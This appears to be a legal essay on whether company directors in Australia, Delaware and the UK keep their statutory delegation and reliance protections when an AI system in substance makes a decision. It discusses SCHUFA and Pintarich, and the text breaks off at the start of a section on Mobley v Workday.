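# Relying on delegates when an AI system in substance makes the decision

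## The rules that let directors delegate to and rely on other people

Company directors may delegate work to other people and rely on what they say without being responsible for every mistake those people make. This protection applies on certain conditions, chiefly that the director had good reason to think the other person competent. Lawmakers wrote those conditions with employees, accountants, lawyers and bankers in mind. Such people now do part of their work with artificial intelligence (AI), and in some cases the AI system in substance makes the decision and a person passes it on. It is unsettled whether the director is still protected in those cases. Andrew Bell (2026), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, raised the question in his public lecture *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* and left it open.

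### The board and its duty of care

A company can act only through people, and the law holds its board of directors answerable for how those people run it. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Section 141 of the Delaware Code, *Board of directors* (2024), places a corporation's business under its board, which may manage the business itself or direct others who do. In practice, others do nearly all of the managing. Some directors are executives with full-time jobs in the company. The rest, the non-executives, mainly read papers that management has prepared and attend board and committee meetings.

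Every director owes the company a duty of care. In Australia, section 180(1) of the Corporations Act 2001 requires the care and diligence that a reasonable person would exercise in the same office at a company in the same circumstances. The UK government's *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006) explain that section 174 of the Act combines an objective and a subjective test. Directors are held to the knowledge, skill and experience reasonably expected of anyone doing their job, and also to any more that they actually have, so an accountant on the board must read the accounts as an accountant would.

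A director who does nothing falls below any version of the standard. The managing director of Lexi Holdings, a property lender, dishonestly took about £59.6 million from it between 2002 and 2006. Two of his sisters sat on the board for much of that time but played no part in its affairs. The trial judge held that their total inactivity was itself a breach of duty. The judge added that lacking the knowledge the job required was no excuse for a director, as the Court of Appeal recounted in *Lexi Holdings Plc v Luqman & Ors* (2009).

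But nobody expects directors to check everything. Jørgensen and Heide (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, point out that boards meet periodically, work part-time and depend heavily on information from management, and that standards of care developed around those limits. A bank's board that meets ten times a year could not re-examine even one day's loan applications. If its members were personally liable for every bad loan, few sensible people would serve. H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance* (2023), part of an open law-school casebook, gives much the same reason for Delaware's rule. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), an Australian judge accepted that directors need not have infinite knowledge or ability.

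### Delegation and reliance

The law treats delegation by directors differently from reliance. *Delegation* means that a director gives another person the power to make a decision that is legally the director's. *Reliance* means that the director makes the decision based on information or advice from another person.

If an insurance company's board authorises the claims manager to settle any claim under $1 million, that is delegation, and the directors may never hear of most of the settlements. If the board asks an actuary how much money to hold against future claims, reads the answer and sets the amount, that is reliance. The directors made the decision, and the question afterwards is whether they were right to trust the figure. Delegation and reliance can be hard to distinguish. A board that approves a long paper in five minutes has formally relied on it but has in practice let its author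 decide.

### Australia: sections 198D, 190 and 189

Australia has the fullest written rules of the three jurisdictions, all of them in the Corporations Act. Section 198D lets directors delegate any of their powers to a committee of directors, a single director, an employee or "any other person", unless the company's constitution (its internal rulebook) provides otherwise. On Bell's reading, an AI system is not a person in this sense, so a board cannot delegate to one directly. A delegate must follow the directors' directions, and a delegate's act has the same effect as an act of the directors.

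The price of this freedom is in section 190(1). A director answers for what the delegate does with the power as though the directors had done it themselves. Taken alone, that would be harsh, since it would attach to a director who had chosen well and seen no sign of trouble. Section 190(2) lifts the responsibility from a director who held two beliefs:

- The director believed, on reasonable grounds and at all times, that the delegate would use the power in line with the company's constitution and the duties that the Act lays on directors.
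- The director believed that the delegate was "reliable and competent in relation to the power delegated". The director must have held this belief on reasonable grounds and in good faith, and after "proper inquiry if the circumstances indicated the need for inquiry".

The competence test concerns the director's belief that the delegate is reliable and competent, and much of the later argument about AI depends on it. The belief must relate to the particular task delegated, since a good marketing manager is not necessarily competent to hedge the company's currency risk. The test was not wholly new when Parliament enacted it in 1999. Bell notes that Santow J, in *ASIC v Adler*, treated the "reasonable grounds" requirement as codifying what judges already demanded.

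Under section 189, a court must treat a director's reliance on certain information, or professional or expert advice, as reasonable unless someone proves the contrary. The information or advice must come from one of four sources: an employee whom the director believes on reasonable grounds to be reliable and competent in the matter; a professional adviser or expert, if the director believes on reasonable grounds that the matter falls within that person's competence; a fellow director or officer acting within their authority; or a board committee on which the director did not serve. The director must also have relied on it in good faith and after "making an independent assessment of the information or advice". How much assessment is enough depends on the director's knowledge of the company and how complicated the company is.

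To keep the protection of section 189, a director has to evaluate the work, whereas section 190(2) requires the director to evaluate the delegate but not the delegate's individual decisions. The test as written is therefore less demanding when a board delegates the whole decision to a manager who uses an AI tool than when it takes the manager's report and decides for itself.

### Delaware: section 141(e)

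Delaware's rule on reliance fully protects directors and members of board committees when they rely in good faith on the corporation's records, or on information, opinions, reports and statements that its officers, employees or board committees have presented to it. The protection also covers material from "any other person" if the director reasonably believes that the matter lies within that person's "professional or expert competence", and the corporation, or someone acting for it, used reasonable care in selecting the person.

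Read literally, the text applies those two conditions only to reliance on outsiders, so a director who relies on the chief financial officer needs only good faith. Lawyers tend to read in a requirement that the reliance also be reasonable. The H2O casebook applies that requirement to all reliance, and Uebler, in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, describes the section as a defence for directors who rely reasonably and in good faith. Uebler argues that the defence should cover even directors with a personal interest in the transaction.

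Section 141(e) covers only reliance. The board of a company formed since mid-1996 may delegate nearly all of its powers to committees of one or more directors, but it must keep control of bylaw changes and most matters that require a stockholder vote. Section 141 has no list of conditions for delegating to a manager like Australia's. Delaware's judges police delegation to managers mainly through the oversight duty, which requires directors and officers to try in good faith to set up systems that report serious risks and to heed what they report.

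### The United Kingdom: sections 173 and 174, and *Re Barings (No 5)*

The UK has no statutory equivalent of either Australian safe harbour, so British directors must work from their general duties and how judges have interpreted them. Section 173 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires a director to "exercise independent judgment". A director does not breach this duty by following an agreement that the company has duly made, or by acting in a way that the company's constitution authorises. According to the government's notes on section 173, the duty does not confer a power to delegate or block one that the constitution confers, so a UK board must find its authority to delegate in the company's articles. Directors may also rely on advice, as the law firm RPC explains in *Oscars 2026* (2026), provided they use their own judgment in deciding whether to follow it.

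How closely a director must watch a delegate is a question that Parliament left to the courts, and the leading answer came out of a bank failure. In 1995 the Barings banking group collapsed under enormous losses from unauthorised derivatives trading by Nick Leeson, the general manager of its Singapore futures business, as Gray recounts in *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Baker & Others*. The government then asked the High Court to disqualify some of the group's directors. In *In Re Barings Plc* (1998), which lawyers usually cite as *Re Barings (No 5)*, Jonathan Parker J stated three propositions:

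1. Directors have a continuing duty, together and individually, to learn and keep up enough knowledge of the business to do their job.
2. They may delegate particular functions to people below them in management and trust those people's competence and integrity "to a reasonable extent". Delegating, however, "does not absolve a director from the duty to supervise".
3. No universal rule fixes how much supervision is enough. It depends on the facts of the case, including the director's role in the company.

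The Court of Appeal dismissed an appeal in *In re Barings plc (No 5)* (2000), and the propositions remain good law. Judge Prentis quoted from the first two in *ES Manufacturing Ltd, Re* in April 2026. *Barings* decided whether people were fit to be directors, not whether they owed the company money, and the Court of Appeal observed that a person may be unfit without having breached any duty. Judges have nevertheless applied the propositions in compensation claims. In 2024 Leech J drew on *Barings* in claims against former directors of the failed retailer BHS. As Alexander, Stonefrost and Willson explain in *Magnum Opus on Wrongful Trading and Misfeasance*, he held that a director's duties are personal and that a board which delegates management functions must keep monitoring how others perform them.

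Leech J was more generous about professional advice. Directors who rely on reputable professionals have, at first sight, done their duty, but how much the advice counts depends on the scope of the adviser's engagement, the instructions and assumptions behind the advice, its content, and how far the directors actually relied on it. Lord Woolf had already stated the outer limit on delegation in *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Griffiths* (1997), where he said that delegation is permissible and often necessary, "but total abrogation of responsibility is not".

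### The rules side by side

| | Australia, delegation (ss 198D, 190) | Australia, reliance (s 189) | Delaware, reliance (§ 141(e)) | UK (ss 173, 174; *Re Barings (No 5)*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may the director trust? | A board committee, a director, an employee or any other person | An employee, a professional adviser or expert, another director or officer, or a committee on which the director did not serve | Officers, employees, board committees, and outsiders whom the company selected with reasonable care | Delegates whom the company's constitution permits; professional advisers |
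| What must the director believe about competence? | That the delegate is reliable and competent for the power in question, and will respect directors' duties | For employees, that they are reliable and competent; for experts, that the matter is within their competence; for colleagues, nothing express | For outsiders, that the matter is within their competence; for insiders, nothing express | No set formula; trust in competence and integrity must stay reasonable |
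| When must the director inquire? | When circumstances indicate the need | No separate trigger in the text | No trigger in the text; good faith sets the limit | Supervision continues throughout; its extent depends on the facts |
| Must the director make an assessment of their own? | Not of each decision | Yes, in every case | Not in the text | For advice, yes: the director must judge whether to follow it |

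### Safe harbours, the business judgment rule and the burden of proof

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a decision-maker from liability if stated conditions hold. Its protection does not show that the decision was a good one, and a decision-maker who does not qualify may still avoid liability. For example, an Australian director who fails to qualify under section 189 loses the presumption that the reliance was reasonable, but may still persuade a court that it was. Failing to qualify under section 190(2) is more serious, because the director is then responsible for the delegate's conduct.

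Years after a decision, it can be hard to show what a director believed and why, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. For delegation in Australia, Bell expects the director who claims the protection to justify the trust placed in the delegate. For reliance, once the conditions of section 189 are met, the other side must prove that the reliance was unreasonable. In a British disqualification case, the government carries the burden throughout. Prentis repeated the view from *Barings* that the burden of proving incompetence is heavy, although the standard of proof is still the civil one, the balance of probabilities.

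The business judgment rule is a safe harbour of another sort. It protects the director's own decision, where the rules above protect a director's trust in somebody else. Australia's version is section 180(2) of the Corporations Act. A director or officer who makes a business judgment satisfies the duty of care if they:

- make the judgment in good faith for a proper purpose;
- have no material personal interest in its subject matter;
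- inform themselves about the subject matter to the extent they reasonably believe appropriate; and
- rationally believe that the judgment is in the company's best interests.

The last condition is easy to meet, since a belief fails only if no reasonable person in the director's position would hold it. In a 2018 case that Bell quotes, Elliott J explained that a belief can be rational even if the reasoning behind it is unconvincing, so long as there was some arguable reasoning. The director must also have made a judgment. Austin J held in *ASIC v Rich* (2009) that the defence covers only a decision that the director consciously made, so it does not protect a director who never considered the matter. On current authority the director must prove all of these elements, though in *ASIC v Bekier* (2026) Lee J recorded a suggestion that the rule may work as a presumption in the director's favour.

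Delaware's business judgment rule, which its judges developed, presumes that directors decided on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they served the company. A plaintiff must rebut that presumption. British courts have no rule by this name but reach similar results. In the BHS case, Leech J held that a decision breaches the duty of care only if it went beyond an error of commercial judgment and no reasonable director would have made it.

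Bell thinks it extremely doubtful that a director who simply adopts an AI system's recommendation could meet the Australian conditions for the defence, because the reasoning has to be the director's own. Bell also quotes the law professor Patrick O'Malley, who argues that courts will increasingly ask whether a board used every AI tool that could have informed it. If both are right, a director could lose the protection by relying on the system too much or by ignoring it.

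### Opaque systems

An opaque system, often called a black box, is an AI system whose route from input to output nobody can fully trace or explain. In an ordinary computer program, a patient reader can follow the steps that a programmer wrote. Developers instead train most current AI systems on large collections of examples, adjusting enormous numbers of internal settings until the outputs are right. The system calculates each answer from a great many of these settings at once, and few of them correspond to anything a person would recognise as a reason. The vendor may also keep the data and design secret, so that a customer knows even less than the engineers do. A chatbot will readily give reasons if asked, but it generates them by the same process, and they may not describe how it reached its answer.

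### How far boards and managers use AI

About two in five directors of American public companies report using AI in their oversight role, according to PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, which was published in September 2026 and questioned roughly 600 directors. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* puts the share at 40%, up from 35% a year earlier. In PwC's *Board effectiveness*, a survey of 523 executives published in May 2026, 99% thought the board should be using AI for oversight.

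Companies know rather little about how their directors use AI. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) reports a March and April 2026 survey of 92 public and 14 private companies, answered mainly by corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers. Although one would expect these people to know, 71% of public-company respondents were unsure whether directors had used AI in work for meetings during the past six months. Some 47% of the public companies did not expressly support such use, and 51% had no policy on it for the board. Only 8% had told directors to expect human review, source validation or accuracy checks of AI output. The sample is small, with 72 to 87 answers to each of these questions.

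In April 2026, Bell's researchers checked the public board charters of 21 of Australia's largest listed companies and found that none mentioned generative AI, the kind that writes text. But Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, reports that 49% of directors said their boards were reviewing which decisions should stay with humans. That figure comes from a survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs by Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards.

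There is less evidence about managers, whose work reaches the board as papers and recommendations, and it is older. In a March 2025 survey by the UK's Institute of Directors, which Bell cites, 62.5% of business leaders used AI at work, about half of them only "sometimes". The share is probably higher now. Comments in the Deloitte survey also suggest that some staff use AI to prepare board papers, which a director reading them might never notice. None of these surveys measured how often managers adopt a system's answer unchanged.

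### A competent person behind the work

Every rule in the table depends on a person. The Australian director must believe the delegate or employee to be competent, the Delaware director relies on an outsider's expertise, and the British director may trust subordinates within reason. The drafters and judges assumed that whoever gave the board a figure had worked it out, or at least understood it well enough to answer questions and notice when it looked wrong. Directors could therefore rely on their belief about the person without knowing the work themselves.

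Suppose the insurer's claims manager has twenty years' experience and a spotless record, but has begun to approve whatever amount an opaque system proposes. The directors may sincerely, reasonably and correctly believe that the manager is competent, but that belief may give them almost no basis for judging whether the settlements are sound.

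## Whether the law lets a director rely on an AI system directly

The insurer's board might let the system settle claims without a claims manager, or the directors might take their figure for future claims straight from a system, with no actuary involved. Some organisations have come close to this. Bell recounts that in 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, gave an algorithm called Vital observer status on its board, and the directors agreed not to invest unless Vital corroborated the decision. In 2024 the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales announced that a chatbot named Alice Ing would advise its board.

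Such titles have no legal effect. The statutory rules on delegation and reliance protect a director who trusted a person, and an AI system is not a person under current law.

### The requirement of a person in Australia

Australian law counts a company as a person, so a board may delegate to an outside firm as well as to an employee. A delegate must have legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and owe duties in one's own name, and Australian law has not given that to software. The rule for directors themselves is stricter, since section 201B(1) of the Corporations Act allows only individuals aged 18 or over to be directors.

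On Bell's reading, section 198D does not extend to AI systems, so a director who delegates to one has no protection. Ashour, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, suggests that a company's constitution could authorise delegation to AI, because section 198D begins "Unless the company's constitution provides otherwise". This argument is weak in Australia, because a company's constitution cannot change what "person" means in an Act of Parliament, and the protection in section 190(2) applies only to delegation under section 198D.

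Ashour's argument works better in the UK, where the power to delegate comes from the company's constitution. Section 171 of the Companies Act requires directors to act within that constitution, so a board could rely on a clause permitting delegation to AI to answer a complaint that it had exceeded its powers, but not a complaint that it had been careless.

Section 189, on reliance, gives a director equally little room to rely on an AI system directly. Because an AI system is not an employee, a fellow director or a board committee, it could only qualify as a professional adviser or expert. Bell reads that category as requiring a person who gave or prepared the advice, and concludes that the section "does not appear to provide a guaranteed safe harbour" for a director who relies on a system's output. Bell describes *ASIC v Bekier*, decided in 2026, as the first Australian judgment to reflect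 on directors' use of AI, so this reading rests on the wording of the Act, not on decided cases.

### California, Delaware and South Africa

California's section 309(b) lets directors rely only on officers or employees they believe to be reliable and competent, on "counsel, independent accountants or other persons" in matters they believe to be within those persons' expertise, and on board committees. A commentary on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, suggests that AI might count among the "other persons", because California's Corporations Code barely defines "person". A court would probably resist this reading, because judges commonly interpret general words at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before them, and here those refer to lawyers and independent accountants, who are licensed professionals.

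Delaware's section 141(e) also refers to "any other person", but one item on its list, the corporation's own records, is not tied to a person. If the insurer's system writes directly into the company's books, a director could argue that its entries are records. That may be right for a log of last month's payments, but it is less convincing for a forecast or a recommendation, because the section covers opinions and reports separately and ties them to whoever presented them.

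A draft bill suggests that lawyers in Delaware also think existing law does not count software as a "person". The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create an "artificial intelligence company", which an AI agent would manage without routine human supervision. The bill would add AI agents to the state's ordinary definition of "person", but only where the word refers to the manager of such a company. This addition would probably be unnecessary if the definition already covered software. The expanded definition would apply only within the bill's own chapter, so it would not help a director of an ordinary corporation who relied on an AI system. The bill was still a draft on 19 November 2026, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026), and Spotlight Delaware (2026) expects its introduction in 2027.

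In medicine, by contrast, a Delaware Act in force since April 2026 bars AI agents from holding a licence as a physician or nurse and from using those titles, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

In South Africa, too, a director cannot rely on an AI system as an adviser. Section 76 of the Companies Act of 2008 lets directors delegate to and rely on persons, including employees, professional advisers and board committees. The Act's definition of a person includes juristic persons such as companies, but software is neither a human being nor a company. A director may still use an AI system as a tool or rely on a qualified person who interprets its output.

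### What a director loses outside the safe harbour

None of these provisions forbids a director to consult an AI system or use a spreadsheet. A director who uses either is doing their own work with a tool, and the tool does not have to be a person. But the director is then responsible for that work and cannot defend it by claiming to have relied on an adviser.

Suppose two Australian insurers each set aside $400 million for future claims and turn out to need $460 million. One board got its figure from an actuary and the other from an AI system, and both boards questioned the figure before adopting it. The companies fail, and their liquidators sue the directors for lack of care. Only the board that used the actuary benefits from the presumption in section 189.

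Even if the board lacks the presumption, the liquidator still has to prove a breach by showing that reasonable directors of such a company would not have relied on the system as these directors did. In *ASIC v Healey*, which Bell quotes, the judge expected each director to take "a diligent and intelligent interest in the information available". Directors who had seen how the system performed on past claims, compared its figure with earlier years and asked about the difference might well meet that standard.

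The formal legal positions of the two boards therefore differ less than the term "safe harbour" suggests, but the difference is likely to be greater in court. The actuary can give evidence about the method and the assumptions. The board that relied on the AI system has only the output, any test results it kept, and its own account of why it trusted them. If that evidence is limited, a judge may infer that nobody took much care.

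In Delaware, a director who cannot use section 141(e) loses its full protection but keeps the presumption of the business judgment rule, and a plaintiff who alleges carelessness must generally show gross negligence. British directors have no statutory safe harbour, and one who relied on software could not claim the favourable starting point that Leech J gave to reliance on reputable professionals in the BHS case.

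The law is less clear when an Australian board tries to delegate a power to an AI system. Section 190(1), which makes directors responsible for a delegate, and section 190(2), which can relieve them of that responsibility, both apply only to a delegation under section 198D. If software cannot be a delegate, neither subsection applies on a literal reading, and the question is whether the directors took reasonable care in letting the system settle claims. A court might instead treat every settlement as the directors' own act, with no defence that they trusted the system. Bell does not choose between these readings, though the difference could be large for a board whose system had settled ten thousand claims, nearly all correctly.

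### The vendor as the expert

The firm that developed or sold the system is normally a company, which is a person in law, and it may well be an expert in some field. A director might therefore claim to have relied on the vendor rather than the software. This argument depends on what the vendor advised on.

Suppose the vendor told the insurer that its system had predicted claims costs to within 5% in tests on other insurers' data. Because the vendor gave that information on a matter it knew about, the directors have a fair case for protection if they relied on it in deciding to buy the system. But the system generated the $400 million figure months later from the insurer's own data, which the vendor may never have seen. Section 189 covers advice that an expert has "given or prepared", and it is hard to argue that the vendor prepared a figure it did not know existed.

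The vendor may also be expert in the wrong subject. A careful tender process would meet Delaware's requirement of reasonable care in selecting an outsider, but the vendor's software engineers would still not be actuaries. A British court would probably reach the same view by looking, as Leech J did, at what the company had engaged the adviser to do. If the vendor had no instructions about this insurer's reserves, it has given no advice about them.

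In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks takes the user's side of the problem and asks when AI systems, and the firms behind them, should owe fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty and care that bind lawyers, trustees and directors. For Marks, much depends on how a system is presented. Firms deliberately market some systems for roles that trusted professionals have traditionally filled, while users attribute to other systems an authority that nobody claimed for them. But Marks adds that the deployer, the firm that offers the system to users, "does not become the user's doctor or lawyer". By the same reasoning, the developer of a general-purpose chatbot does not become the user's actuary, however well the chatbot answers actuarial questions.

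Customisation weakens the argument further. Bell asks whether liability should depend on the customer's ability to modify a system and curate the data behind it. If the insurer has retrained the system on its own claims and changed the settings, the output depends less on the vendor's work and more on that of the insurer's own staff.

The director's case is strongest when the vendor's specialists run the system on the insurer's data, check the results and sign a report to the board, because those specialists knew the company's facts and advised on its reserves. But the directors are then relying on people who used an AI system, rather than on the system directly.

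### Whether the law should recognise AI systems

In a 2020 passage that Bell quotes, Natania Locke and Helen Bird expected information and advice to come increasingly from systems acting without human authors, so that the reliance provisions might become "unnecessarily restrictive or in need of amendment". Suppose an AI system has estimated claims costs consistently better than the actuary for several years. The board would get the presumption in section 189 only if it relied on the actuary's worse estimate. A cautious board could ask an employee to put their name to the system's figure, but this would add no knowledge.

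Li (2024), in *Artificial Fiduciaries*, goes much further and would assign fiduciary duties to AI systems themselves, a proposal that Heminway (2026) reviews in *Bots as Corporate Directors?*. Li would seat AI systems as a minority of a board's independent directors, in a role "between a human fiduciary and a tool", in the hope that they would be more independent of management than many human directors. Company law would have to drop the rule that directors be human, guarantee a number of human seats, set terms and voting rights for the artificial directors, and let shareholders sue them. Li would judge their care largely by the quality of the training data and of the procedures for selecting and evaluating them, and would still hold their outputs to established standards of conduct.

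Li anticipates several objections, including opacity, hidden bias and the risk that human directors would give the system's output too much weight. Heminway remains unconvinced that boards should start commissioning such systems, but also asks how different they would be from the public AI tools that directors already use, which were not designed for boards.

A more basic objection is that an AI system cannot bear the consequences of a mistake. A court can order a negligent director to pay damages or disqualify the director from running companies, and a professional body can strike off a negligent actuary. An AI system owns nothing, holds no licence, and can be deployed at another company the next day under another name. Li's shareholder suits would therefore need to be backed by a fund or an insurance policy, which some human or company would have to pay for. Rhee argues in *Do AIs Dream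 of Electric Duties?* that, as a general principle, no autonomous thing should operate a firm if the law cannot apply duty and accountability to it.

Delaware's draft bill is meant to supply the missing accountability. The artificial intelligence company could sue and be sued. Its single owner would have to capitalise it adequately in cash and add more when necessary. The law would presume that the AI agent knew whatever it could derive from its training and intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts, so a claimant would not have to prove a machine's state of mind. The Court of Chancery could dissolve the company for cause. In a Fortune commentary (2026), Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, the chief executive of the AI firm Norm Ai, argue that legal form creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". The Next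 Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that Patibanda-Sanchez would run the scheme and that Nay founded the firm building it.

Under Delaware's plan, the owner of a company with adequate capital would not be liable for the AI agent's acts merely because the owner controlled the company. The owner would still be liable for using the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or for knowingly or carelessly letting it trade outside its stated purpose. Jenkins (2026) asks why anyone would want to shield owners in this way, and reports that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts the shield would work. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that in October 2026 James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan.

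Under the bill, an artificial intelligence company would be a legal entity separate from its owner, so another company's board could hire one as an adviser and argue that it was "any other person" under section 141(e). If the argument succeeded, the directors would meet the requirement that they rely on a person without learning anything about whether the software was any good.

The objection about accountability is stronger against AI directors than against AI advice. Section 189 already protects directors who rely on a junior employee whom nobody would sue for $60 million, because its competence test does not depend on the employee's ability to pay. A legislature could extend that test to AI systems, but it would have to specify what makes a system competent, and adding "or an AI system" to the list would not do that. Under current law, a board gets the protection only if it relies on a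 person rather than directly on the system.

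## When a human's decision is in substance the system's

Most boards will delegate to a person who uses the system. The insurer's board made an ordinary delegation when it let the claims manager settle claims. But if the manager approves whatever amount the system proposes, the system may in practice be deciding the settlements. Bell asks whether this would be "in substance" a delegation to AI, which the Act does not permit and section 190 does not protect.

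The directors' belief in the manager's competence protects them only if they delegated to the manager rather than to the system. Company law has no settled test for when a manager's decision is in substance the system's. A court would need some way to recognise a nominal decision, which is one that a human formally makes without adding anything to the system's output.

In company law, a person whose instructions the directors habitually follow can be a "shadow director", with a director's duties, although nobody appointed them. Bell concludes that an AI system cannot be one because it is not a person. Still, the rule shows that judges are used to asking who really ran a company. In a 2013 English case that Bell quotes, Popplewell J said that directors breach their duty if they let a dominant colleague manipulate them to the point of "total abrogation" of their responsibility. Neither the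 rule nor the case settles how much deference is too much when the director still signs each decision. Courts and regulators in data protection, tax, employment and health insurance have dealt with questions closer to that one.

### SCHUFA and the credit score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the proceedings as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had reached her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

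Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call *SCHUFA*, a court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether a credit score could itself be such a decision. The CJEU held that it could, if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

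The CJEU reasoned that the word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low, so the score played "a determining role" and significantly affected applicants. The CJEU also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank generally would not have the information to explain it.

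SCHUFA calculated its scores using, in the words of the judgment, "mathematical and statistical procedures". These assign people to groups with similar characteristics and assume that they will behave like the rest of the group. The ruling does not depend on machine learning. The banks still could not see how the method worked, because SCHUFA treated it as a trade secret.

It is still unclear how strongly a lender must draw on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the CJEU took its account of lenders' behaviour from the referring court, so it neither examined how a loan officer used a score nor set a percentage. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to Wiesbaden so that the court there could decide whether a German exemption permits this kind of scoring.

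On the same reasoning, a claims manager who approves the system's figure in almost all cases would leave the real decision with the system. But the *SCHUFA* test depends on how much the output influences the decision, not on how carefully the human reviewed it. It would also cover a loan officer who studied every file and agreed with nearly every low score. That makes sense in data protection, because the applicant needs an explanation of the score whether or not the loan officer was diligent. The test fits Bell's question less well, because a director who trusted a diligent manager has a much better claim to protection than one who trusted a manager who never checked the system's output.

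### Meaningful human involvement in EU, UK and Australian rules

In their guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities say that human oversight must be meaningful and more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If a company routinely applies automatically generated profiles and no person actually influences the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

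The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adopts a similar idea. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act also relaxes the old prohibition, so organisations may take most significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

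The test under these rules is the reviewer's involvement, whereas the test in *SCHUFA* is the output's role in the decision, so the two can lead to different results. The loan officer who studied every file is meaningfully involved under the guidelines, even though the score played a determining role.

From 10 December 2026, organisations subject to Australia's Privacy Act must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty extends to decisions where a computer program does something "substantially and directly related" to making the decision. A human signature at the end does not take a decision outside the rule, so there is no need to settle whether the human or the system made it. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, consulted on how to apply the duty in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP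 1) Issues Paper* (2026). A large insurer will probably have to work out which of its decisions the duty covers, which could make it harder for its directors to argue later that they did not know about them.

### *Pintarich* and the need for a mental process

In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, of which roughly $335,000 was interest, and his accountant asked the Office to waive the interest. The officer handling the request, Mr Celantano, typed some details into a computer template, which generated a letter. He did not read it before it went out. The letter agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 and described this "payout figure" as including estimated interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from a bank and paid on time. The Office then said it had never waived the interest, and in 2016 it agreed to waive only a small part.

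All three judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) read the letter as Pintarich had, to mean that the payment would clear the whole debt, but he lost. Moshinsky and Derrington JJ held that a decision to waive the interest required someone to go through "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and then express that conclusion outwardly. Celantano had concluded only that Pintarich could have until the end of January to pay. Because nobody had considered whether to waive the interest, there was no decision to waive it.

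Kerr J dissented. He reasoned that Celantano was doing his job, had authority to waive the interest and had deliberately caused the letter to go out, so to the outside world it was a decision. He compared it to a letter that an officer dictates, gets back from the typist with a mistake, and signs without reading. He also said that the majority's requirement of human thought "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since agencies already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

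The High Court refused Pintarich permission to appeal in October 2018 (Campbell 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*). Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, thought the case raised doubts about whether traditional doctrines still suit automated government, and *Deliberation and automation* argues for a more flexible meaning of "decision".

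The computer system in *Pintarich* was very simple. It merged a few typed details into standard text and could not learn or predict anything. According to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required*, the officer could not customise the letter's wording or its interest calculation.

The majority's test gives Bell's suspicion some support. If the claims manager clicks "approve" without considering the claim, the manager has gone through no mental process about the amount, and the settlement is hard to describe as the manager's exercise of the board's power. But the test is easy to pass, since a manager who glances at a figure and thinks it looks about right has arguably reached a conclusion. It also seems perverse to let the insurer use its own manager's inattention to escape a settlement that a customer has accepted. Kerr J's approach would protect the customer, which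 seems right, but it would not help a court decide whether the directors had trusted a person's judgement or a machine's. The majority accepted that its definition might not apply to every legal issue, so a judge in a company case would have good grounds to treat whether the settlement binds the insurer and whose judgement the directors trusted as separate questions.

In Australian public law, a system that itself makes an administrative decision needs express legislative authority, according to guidance from the office that drafts federal legislation, OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026). The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* reports 46 instances of primary legislation that gives such authority. There is no general framework yet, but iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government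 has asked the Attorney-General to develop one, and Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), a private member's bill introduced in September, proposes one. Lacking this authority tempts an agency to have an official sign whatever the computer produces. Section 198D tempts a board in the same way, since it permits delegation to a person but not to software.

### *Mobley v Workday* and the handing over of hiring

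Workday sells software that employers use to sort job applications. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued it in a federal court in California, alleging that its AI tools screened out applicants based on race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that employers did the hiring.

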